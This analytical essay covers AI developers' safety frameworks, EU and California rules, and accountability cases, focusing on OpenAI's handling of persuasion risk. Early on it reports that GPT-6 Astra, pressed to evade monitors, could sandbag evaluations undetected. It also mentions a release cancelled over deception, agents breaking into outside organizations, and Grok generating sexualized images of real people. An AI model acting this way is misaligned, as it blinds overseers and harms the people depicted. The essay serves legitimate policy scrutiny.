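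The Critical threshold had a different weakness. Version 2 required safeguards that met a Critical standard but did not describe that standard. OpenAI worked out new requirements in August, restarted a large training run under them, and four days later announced that Astra was Critical and its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI may have been right, but it wrote the standard and decided it had met it within a month, so outsiders had no earlier version to compare with the result. OpenAI now describes rigorous safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and is working on a framework for them.

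More capable models could also make test scores less trustworthy. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI found this mainly under adversarial instructions, and its other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules. Still, if a model learned to underperform this way on its own, a threshold that depends on a score could fail without anyone noticing.

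### What makes a rule a gate?

A rule can reliably stop a bad release if the developer tests for the problem beforehand, decides in advance what result is unacceptable, and gives someone the power to hold the model back. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organization METR, finds that developers commonly make related commitments about when they will test, when they would halt development, and how they will oversee the process.

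| Problem | Test before release | Pass mark | Power to stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability | Benchmarks and expert studies | A written definition for the ability; judgment for the safeguards | OpenAI delayed the release and limited access |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | No specific test | None | OpenAI had the power but did not use it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's deception | Alignment tests | A company standard | OpenAI cancelled the release |
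| Political manipulation | A small part of the general Model Spec tests | None tied to release | OpenAI has the power, but no result obliges it to act |

OpenAI could make release depend on a test of its political rule without bringing back a capability threshold. It might write 250 requests for targeted manipulation and 250 for legitimate political writing, then release a model only if it declined at least 95% of the manipulative requests and helped with at least 95% of the legitimate ones. The requirement to help would prevent OpenAI from passing the test by making the model refuse all political requests. A model that truly declined only 90% of manipulative requests would have less than a 1% chance of passing by luck.

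This test would still miss an operation whose individual requests look innocent, so OpenAI would need to test its investigators too. Before releasing a stronger model, it could run ten mock influence operations on the current one and require its staff to find at least eight within two weeks. If they found fewer, it could delay the new model or limit bulk political use. Ten operations is a small sample, but a team with a 50% chance of catching each one would have only about a 5% chance of passing.

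## What do outsiders get told when a risk is handled by policy?

Outsiders learn little from a test before release unless the developer publishes the result. OpenAI promises to publish results for the risks in its threshold system, but makes no such promise about persuasion. The EU's code of practice partly fills this gap. Developers that follow it must assess harmful manipulation and report the results to a regulator, though the public may see only a summary.

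### What does OpenAI publish about persuasion?

In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises that for major releases it will publish what it tested, the results for each Tracked Category, and its reasons for releasing the model. If a model is above a High threshold, OpenAI also promises information about the safeguards. It may redact or summarize any of this to protect safety or its intellectual property.

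| Information | A Tracked Category, such as cybersecurity | Persuasion and influence operations |
|---|---|---|
| Test results at a major release | Promised | No promise |
| Reasons for releasing the model | Promised | No promise that covers persuasion |
| Safeguards | Promised for models above High | OpenAI publishes the rules, but doesn't promise to report how well they work |
| Misuse found after release | No promise | Voluntary threat reports |

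The change showed up immediately in OpenAI's system cards. The cards for o1 and GPT-4.5 had included persuasion tests and a Medium rating. The card for o3 and o4-mini, published the day after version 2, reported capability ratings only for the three new Tracked Categories. The gpt-oss model card also left out persuasion tests.

The GPT-5 system card reported tests of sycophancy, and in October 2025 OpenAI added results on emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to a chatbot. These tests could help protect lonely users, but they don't measure whether a model can change voters' minds. Version 2 doesn't require OpenAI to update its old persuasion figures, so people must rely mainly on outside experiments to learn how much more persuasive its models have become.

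The threat reports describe real campaigns in far more detail than a system card would, but OpenAI could stop publishing them without breaking any commitment in the Preparedness Framework. The promise about Tracked Categories is also voluntary, but outsiders can check it more easily because they can see when a system card has no section on cybersecurity. They can't tell when a threat report has left out an influence operation.

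### What does the EU's Code of Practice require?

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it describes as having systemic risk. It presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), cautions that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

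The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text, which names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Under the Code, a model poses a risk of harmful manipulation if it could help someone use persuasion, deception or personalized targeting to strategically distort what people believe or do. The targets can be whole populations or a few people with important decisions to make. A network of fake voters aimed at a whole country would fit this definition more easily than it fits the targeting rule in OpenAI's Model Spec.

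Developers can't leave out manipulation, even if they consider another risk more urgent. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reads the Code as requiring them to assess all four risks in every case.

The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the Code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the commitments on manipulation. Meta declined to sign because it thought the Code restricted innovation, as Euronews (2025) reported. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign must still show by other means that it complies with the Act.

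The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot aren't on the Commission's list. This matters for influence operations because some Chinese operators were already trying downloadable Chinese models in late 2025.

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must evaluate it for each of the four risks, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk isn't acceptable, the signatory can't go ahead. It must then report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

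| What the signatory provides | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Its full safety framework | AI Office | Within five business days of approving it |
| A Model Report on each model's risks and safeguards | AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith and has an interim report |
| Updated Model Reports | AI Office | After important changes, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions |
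| Reports of serious incidents | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Summaries of the framework and Model Reports | The public | Only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |

A Model Report must contain much more than a typical system card. The developer must justify its decision to release the model, provide all the relevant test results, and include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk from a model whose abilities testers have fully drawn out.

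The developer must also tell the AI Office how it intends the model to behave, including which topics it should refuse. For OpenAI, the Model Spec becomes part of the evidence. Officials can compare the Model Spec's rule on political manipulation with results from the finished model, while the public may have only the rule.

The Code also affects developers that rely on monitoring. The more a developer relies on a particular safeguard to judge a risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard, including against people trying to defeat it. It must also consider how often people have already got around the safeguard. If OpenAI relies mainly on investigators to control influence operations, it should be collecting evidence on the share of operations they miss.

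### How much of this reaches the public?

The public may learn very little. Developers can remove commercially sensitive information from the summaries they publish, and EU confidentiality rules protect what they send to the AI Office. Developers don't have to publish a Model Report summary at all if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed.

To use this exemption, a developer must show that the new model scores no higher on tests of the specific risk, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. A developer seeking the exemption for manipulation would need a manipulation test, and one that only monitors its users after release has no score to compare.

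The Code gives independent researchers a better chance of finding things out for themselves. Signatories must normally have qualified outsiders evaluate a model before release, unless they search for suitable evaluators and can't find any. After release, they must give some outside researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the researchers' findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them. A researcher could use this access to measure how persuasive a model is when it doesn't refuse.

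The duty to report incidents is less useful for influence operations. Deadlines depend on the harm: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The 15-day deadline also covers breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A large operation that used a model to stop people from voting might qualify as such a breach. Most of the operations that OpenAI and Anthropic have exposed probably wouldn't, so a developer could ban dozens of them without filing an incident report.

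### Can the AI Office enforce these duties?

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime, the AI Office held what it called technical compliance dialogues with developers. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says these talks are still the Commission's first choice. If they fail, the Commission can demand information or access to a model, require safeguards, and have the model restricted or withdrawn.

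The Commission can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). For a company with €40 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. Another regulation, in force since August 10, covers how the Commission evaluates models, chooses independent experts and runs cases that may end in a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

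The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The office has also set up tools for complaints and whistleblowers. These could matter for the risk of manipulation, because an employee may know about a weak test that no outsider could discover.

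In a speech quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Monitoring is the safeguard OpenAI prefers for manipulation, so the AI Office could use that request to ask what share of influence operations OpenAI detects and how it knows.

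So far, hacking and loss of control have received much more public attention than manipulation. Constantin relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their agents broke into outside organizations. The European Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on October 9, which covered models escaping control, model monitoring, and AI that improves itself. These are reasonable priorities after the incidents of summer 2026, but they leave less time for manipulation.

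The AI Office also has to judge developers partly by standards the developers write themselves. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that developers don't have to disclose important choices, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, as decisions. She proposes a public list of such choices, which would still leave developers free to make them. Signatories of the Code have to justify their release decisions and keep a record of key decisions for the AI Office, so for them the problem is less serious than she suggests. But her proposal would still help the public, who don't automatically see those records.

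### Does OpenAI's framework satisfy the Code?

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published on May 28, 2026, serves as the company's safety framework under California law and as the public summary of the framework OpenAI must give the AI Office. It lists the same four systemic risks as the Code but treats manipulation very differently from the other three.

| Risk | Risk tiers | Does OpenAI estimate probability and severity? |
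|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three | Yes |
| CBRN | Three | Yes |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly exploratory | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | None described | Not yet |

OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. In the same section, it warns that "this risk tier" may change substantially, but the document doesn't describe any tier.

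The gap may exist because OpenAI had no current levels for manipulation to reuse. It had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework a year before it announced the document. In the announcement, OpenAI explained that it applies relevant parts of the framework to legal requirements. The top two tiers for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons closely match the framework's High and Critical levels.

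Based on the public text, OpenAI doesn't appear to meet the Code's requirements for manipulation, one of the Code's four named risks. For each of these risks, signatories must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the model's current level. The Code allows other criteria only where tiers are unsuitable and the risk is not one of the four, so OpenAI can't avoid the requirement by arguing, even correctly, that tiers don't suit manipulation.

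A second problem is that OpenAI says it doesn't yet estimate the probability and severity of harm from manipulation. The Code requires these estimates for each risk but accepts rough ones, so the difficulty of making a precise estimate is a weak reason to make none. OpenAI could, for example, rate the probability of a major influence operation as moderate and its impact as high.

There is still a reasonable case for OpenAI:

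- The full framework may contain more than the public summary. OpenAI could have given the AI Office a tier that it didn't publish, which would explain the stray reference.
- The Code itself requires monitoring after release. Its drafters also want regulators to recognize other methods if a developer can show that they work at least as well and more efficiently.
- Signing the Code is voluntary, so a departure from it doesn't automatically break the AI Act. OpenAI could try to show that it meets the Act's requirements in another way.
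- The Commission has accepted that signatories may need time to put all of the Code's measures into practice.

The possibility of an unpublished tier is the most important of these because it could change the answer completely. The argument about other methods is weaker because OpenAI would have to show that monitoring works as well as an assessment before release, and it has published no estimate of how many influence operations its monitoring misses. The argument about time was more convincing in 2025 than it is now, more than a year after the duties took effect.

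The difficulty of the subject doesn't explain the missing tier either. OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory too, but it still wrote three of them. Google DeepMind gives almost the same warning about its manipulation threshold, but it still defined and tested it.

OpenAI could probably meet the Code's wording with a fairly simple tier. For example, it might say that a model reaches the next tier if it shifts people's views twice as far as expert human debaters do in the same experiment. This tier would be measurable and, if current models scored lower, would be above them, as the Code requires. OpenAI would then have to run the experiment and tell the AI Office the result, though this wouldn't settle how much harm such a model would cause.

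The AI Office doesn't appear to have said publicly whether it considers OpenAI's approach sufficient, and no independent assessor seems to have ruled on it. The Code invokes the precautionary principle for risks where poor data prevents a complete assessment. That is hard to reconcile with leaving manipulation as the only risk without an estimate.

### Could an influence operation count as a catastrophe in California?

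California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk has two parts. A model must be able to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve at least one of three things:

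- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

Almost no influence operation would meet both parts. Suppose a government uses a model to spread a false rumor, and the resulting riot kills 60 people. The deaths would meet the first part, but the campaign would fail the second because people ran it and spreading a rumor isn't one of the three kinds of conduct. A covert campaign that changed an election result without violence or property loss wouldn't meet even the first part.

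Fraud comes closer to qualifying. If an AI agent acting on its own tricked 110,000 people out of $10,000 each, the loss would be $1.1 billion, and the agent's conduct could count as theft by false pretenses. But the fraud would qualify only if a court treated all those thefts as a single incident.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the same figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion, which are far lower than those in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI may have removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 because the harm seemed too small. That reason is much weaker under the lower figures, and the newer framework's definition of manipulation includes undermining democratic processes.

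SB 53's reporting duties also don't cover ordinary influence operations. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries caused by a model being stolen, tampered with or out of control, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer that finds and bans a network of fake voters doesn't have to report it. The public won't see the reports that are required, because the state plans to publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027.

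The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. This could discourage companies from making precise promises. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, which leaves very little to enforce. If it promised to test every model for manipulation and then skipped a test, the attorney general might have a case, although the law's focus on catastrophic risk makes that uncertain.

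SB 53 makes it harder for a company to change its framework quietly, because a developer must publish its reasons within 30 days of a material change. OpenAI repeats this commitment in its Frontier Governance Framework and adds that it will present material changes to two boards or their committees. To drop manipulation from the framework, OpenAI would have to explain the decision publicly.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, adds little to what developers must report about manipulation. Amendments brought it close to California's law, so most influence operations are unlikely to count as safety incidents in New York either. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

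### How do Google and Anthropic report on manipulation?

Google and Anthropic have signed the same Code as OpenAI, so both have committed to giving the AI Office tiers, estimates and test results for manipulation. Their public disclosures differ considerably.

Google publishes the most about what its models can do. Readers of its Gemini 4 Argon report can examine how Google tested the model for manipulation and disagree with its conclusions, but they can't judge the safeguards in the same way. Since January 2025, Google's threat researchers have published findings on how influence operators use Gemini.

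Anthropic has published more about misuse than about capability. It reported an experiment on its models' persuasiveness in April 2024, and its September 2026 threat report describes nine influence operations in detail. But when Anthropic announced its compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, it listed cyberattacks, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and did not mention manipulation. California's law gave it little reason to mention it. The EU Code does give it a reason, but Anthropic can meet much of its duty under the Code through confidential reports to the AI Office.

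OpenAI's public reporting is closer to Anthropic's than to Google's. Readers can learn a lot about particular campaigns that used ChatGPT, but not whether the next model will make such campaigns more effective. Google has shown that a developer can publish that kind of assessment without obviously helping the people who run these campaigns, since the results mostly describe how volunteers responded to a chatbot. This makes it harder for OpenAI to cite security as a reason not to publish one. That reason is more convincing for a biology test that might reveal how to make a weapon.

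## Who is accountable when the rules fail or are changed?

When a safeguard fails, who is responsible depends on whom the rule binds. A capability threshold commits the developer to act. If OpenAI released a model with High cyber capability before judging its safeguards, it would have broken its own rule, even if no hacker ever used the model. A usage policy restricts what customers may do. When a government office uses ChatGPT to run several hundred fake voters, the office breaks the policy, and OpenAI is formally the injured party in a breach of contract.

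The Model Spec falls between the two. OpenAI addresses it to a model, which nobody can sue or fine, so OpenAI is responsible when the model fails to follow it. But OpenAI presents the Spec as a target and admits that its models sometimes fall short, so it hasn't clearly broken a promise when a model departs from the text. A lawsuit over ChatGPT and a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, have tested how far a developer can rely on these distinctions.

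### How did the Raine family use the Model Spec?

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o defectively and failed to warn users of its dangers. They want damages and a court order requiring better safeguards.

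In October, the family changed its case to accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct rather than reckless indifference, according to its lawyers (TIME, 2025). The change could increase the damages, but the lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew about the risks and disregarded them.

OpenAI's published behavior rules are central to the new version. The table follows Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's law firm wrote.

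| Date of the rules | What they told the model | What the family alleges |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm | This was a clear ban that protected people in crisis |
| May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and don't change or quit the conversation | OpenAI dropped the ban five days before launching GPT-4o, to keep people engaged |
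| February 2025 | Don't encourage or enable self-harm, and try to prevent imminent harm | OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content, weakening the protection again |

The quoted rules show that OpenAI changed its instructions, but not why. The family reads the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, which is broader than its wording. OpenAI could have had a good safety reason for the 2024 change, since a flat refusal may leave someone in distress without help. The family argues more convincingly that OpenAI told the model both to stay in the conversation whatever happened and to avoid enabling self-harm, without explaining what to do when it couldn't do both.

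The 2022 list of content to refuse also included material meant to influence the political process or help a campaign. By October 2025, the Spec allowed a persuasive speech for a candidate and banned only manipulation aimed at particular people or groups. OpenAI narrowed this rule too, but nobody appears to have based a lawsuit on the change.

The family also cites OpenAI's test results. It says GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when tested with single questions, but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it with longer conversations. The family infers that OpenAI had used almost only single questions before release. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so the same written rule may protect a user early in a conversation but not later.

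This argument was much easier to construct because OpenAI had published its rules. If a developer had kept its rules secret, a family suing it would have had to obtain them through the court. This gives developers a reason to publish less, although secrecy would make it harder to show that they had acted responsibly.

### Can a developer blame the user?

In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described serious risk factors from years before he used it (Claims Journal, 2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint quoted only selected parts of his chats. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

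OpenAI also invoked its terms of use, which prohibited users from asking for advice about suicide or self-harm. The company argued that his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had caused or contributed to the harm, according to TechSpot.

This defense relies on the usage policy to assign fault, but a company can't easily call a use unforeseeable when its own terms forbid that use by name. The word "unforeseeable" may not matter much, because lawyers often list every possible defense, including inconsistent ones. Still, a published ban is good evidence that the developer expected people to try what it banned.

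OpenAI's two documents are also poorly coordinated. Someone in a crisis may describe their feelings and ask for dangerous advice in the same conversation. The terms prohibited that request, but the Spec instructed the model to keep talking. If the model then gave a harmful answer, the user's breach of the terms would not explain why it answered that way.

Blaming the user makes more sense for an influence operation, because its operators know they are deceiving people. But the voters they deceive never accepted OpenAI's terms, so a court couldn't hold the operators' breach of contract against the voters, even if it found the operators mainly responsible.

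### Where does the Raine case stand?

The case has not gone to trial. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated February 3, combined it with 11 other lawsuits against OpenAI. OpenAI supported combining the cases, and the Raines opposed it. The court then paused all 12 cases until a new judge could take charge of them.

By August, Judge Ethan Schulman had approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft is also a defendant in the combined litigation. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that four more people or families sued OpenAI in San Francisco on October 14, and that the advocacy group behind those suits expects them to join the combined litigation.

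No court appears to have decided whether OpenAI is liable. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) treats the February order as a sign that lawsuits over AI harm have grown from isolated complaints into large-scale product litigation. Coordinating the cases may eventually produce consistent rulings and save the families from repeating the same work. But more than a year after the Raines sued, OpenAI has released many more models, and the public record still consists mainly of accusations, denials and procedural orders.

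### Who answered for Grok's images?

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis, underwear or sexual poses. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly, including some images of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days.

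xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualization of children. It was less clear about a picture of an adult in a bikini, which can humiliate someone without being pornographic. For the worst images, however, the rule was clear, and xAI's own product was making what the policy told customers not to make.

In early January 2026, Musk and X warned that anyone who used Grok to create illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This was consistent with the policy, which made the user responsible. But unlike someone uploading a picture they already have, these users needed Grok to create one. Musk and X didn't explain in their warning why Grok had produced such content.

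Regulators looked at the company's conduct as well.

| Regulator | Action in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ofcom, the British communications regulator | Opened a formal investigation of X under the Online Safety Act, including whether X had assessed the risks before changing its service |
| California's attorney general | Opened an investigation of xAI, then sent it a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing the illegal images |
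| European Commission | Opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions |

X first limited image generation on its network to paying subscribers, who could still misuse it. On January 14, it announced that it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers. It also promised to block users from creating such images where they were illegal. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after these changes still obtained sexualized images.

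A capability threshold like OpenAI's wouldn't have prevented this. The images seriously harmed the people in them, but the harm was nothing close to thousands of deaths, and other software could already produce similar pictures. xAI needed a simpler check, a test of the new function against its own policy before release. The British and European investigations both covered this kind of risk assessment. Even where a company's policy addresses only its users, the law may require the company to look for problems in advance.

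Unlike voters deceived by an influence operation, the people in the photographs could see what Grok had done to them, and everyone knew which company had made the model. This probably helps explain why regulators acted within weeks.

### Who can change the rules?

Developers can avoid breaking a rule by changing it first, so accountability also depends on how easily they can change the rules. OpenAI has a more formal procedure for changing its Preparedness Framework than for changing its other two documents.

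| Document | Who decides on changes | Internal review | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the board can reverse the decision | A version date and a change log |
| Model Spec | OpenAI | The framework's review doesn't apply | Dated versions and a change log |
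| Usage policies | OpenAI | The framework's review doesn't apply | A change log |

OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year, but doesn't promise to warn the public before changing it. It announced the removal of persuasion in the same document that put it into effect. The change log for version 2 has 12 entries, and the removal of persuasion shares the fourth with several other changes. In another entry, OpenAI gives safety drills lower priority because it prefers continuous testing, and in a third it drops the Low and Medium ratings because they had played no part in how it ran the system. The log shows that a commitment was removed, but doesn't record whether anyone argued for keeping it.

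The Spec's dated versions are in some ways more useful, since readers can compare the full texts, as the Raines' lawyers did. But the family's case depends on who wanted the changes, what evidence they had, and whether colleagues objected, and a public change log doesn't include that information. The document OpenAI publishes to comply with California law comes closer, because the company must give reasons for any material change to it.

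Customers need warning when a usage policy becomes stricter because they may have to change what they do. A looser policy, however, may put people at risk who aren't customers. If OpenAI relaxed its ban on political campaigning, campaigns would gain a useful tool, but any harm might fall on voters, many of whom would not receive a notice sent to customers.

### Who can object to a release?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't veto a release, so someone inside the company who objects to one has to persuade the chief executive or the directors.

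The Raines allege that in 2024 unnamed OpenAI employees overrode recommendations to delay GPT-4o on safety grounds. OpenAI already had the beta version of its framework then. If the allegation is true, a formal process let people object to the release but gave them no power to prevent it.

Under version 2, any employee can also report a possible violation of the framework, and OpenAI promises to investigate and to take corrective action if it finds one. This works best when OpenAI has made a specific commitment. For example, an employee who discovered that managers had skipped the biology tests on a new frontier model could point to the requirement they had ignored. The employee could also complain that the model wrote much better propaganda than its predecessor, but releasing it wouldn't violate the framework.

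Management can still stop such a model, as it stopped GPT-6.1 Astra for deception, but the employee would depend on managers agreeing that the problem was serious enough.

### Can anyone enforce a policy against the company that wrote it?

A customer would have difficulty finding a promise in OpenAI's policies to enforce as a contract. The usage policies mostly describe the customer's duties, and OpenAI says that its models don't always follow the Spec. A business that paid for a service with particular safeguards might have a better claim under its own agreement. People harmed by someone else's use of a model, such as a woman whose photograph was altered or a voter fooled by a fake neighbor, have no agreement to enforce.

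Consumer protection law fits better because it covers misleading statements to the public. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) treats OpenAI's statements about safety as marketing, including its claim that safety is "core to our mission". It also seeks to hold Altman personally liable. Florida cites the Model Spec in arguing that its courts have authority over the OpenAI Foundation, because it says the Foundation publishes the Spec and so sets the rules for a product that Floridians use.

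Eight more states filed similar suits on October 14, 2026. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix. For example, they say the company didn't fulfill a pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research. They also complain that users can easily get around some of the safeguards. These are still allegations, but they show that a state can try to use a voluntary promise against the company that made it. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) traces this kind of enforcement to an earlier suit against the company behind Character.AI, which it calls the first state suit against an AI chatbot.

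A specific promise should be easier to enforce than a general one. A court can determine whether OpenAI published its cybersecurity results with a major release, but it would struggle to decide whether the company had studied persuasion enough, because OpenAI has never said how much it plans to do. A state could have a stronger case about influence operations if OpenAI claimed to catch nearly all of them while its own records showed it caught few.

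A company can face a product liability claim even if it hasn't broken a promise. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a family sued over the death of a 14-year-old who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) explains that the court treated the app as a product for the purposes of the family's claim and let the case continue. The court also let claims proceed against a company that had supplied underlying technology. It decided only that the family had a case to argue, not whether the family was right.

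According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), courts examine particular features instead of trying to decide whether all software is a product. They ask whether a feature resembles something product law already covers, such as a warning, a default setting or a safeguard, and they consider misuse the maker could have foreseen. Under this approach, the Raines can use the 2022 rules without showing that OpenAI had promised to keep them. The rules may help show that a different design was available, though the family would still have to persuade a jury that it was safer.

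Chambers also points out that a company can win such a case and still be badly hurt by it, because the other side may first get to examine its design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments. That prospect could encourage developers to test more carefully, but also to put less in writing.

Product liability does little against influence operations. It mainly compensates people for injuries and damaged property, and a voter who believed a fake comment has usually suffered neither. The voter probably doesn't know that the comment was fake, let alone which model wrote it. The chance of a lawsuit is close to zero, so under Shavell's model of liability, the threat of one gives the developer almost no reason to take more care.

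### Is a threshold much better?

The difference in accountability between developers with capability thresholds and those without may be smaller than it looks. OpenAI wrote its framework, appoints the people who apply it, and can revise it. Outsiders can't sue simply because they think the Safety Advisory Group reached the wrong conclusion. Legal duties in California and the EU now add some outside pressure, but they also cover some of what developers without thresholds do.

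The Raine case is a reason for doubt. OpenAI had a persuasion threshold throughout the conversations the family describes, and removed it four days after Adam Raine's death. The threshold required no extra safeguards for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated Medium.

A threshold does make it easier to find out what managers knew. If a model with High biological capability contributed to a disaster, investigators could ask for the reports and reasoning that version 2 requires OpenAI to document, and see whether someone had ignored a warning. If the records didn't exist, OpenAI would have broken its own framework.

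The Raines have to establish the same kind of facts about what OpenAI knew, but they can't count on a report written for that purpose. Someone investigating a harmful influence operation would have the same difficulty. OpenAI might have relevant emails, test results or investigators' notes, but the framework doesn't require anyone to write down before release how the model could help such an operation, or why OpenAI considered the remaining risk acceptable.
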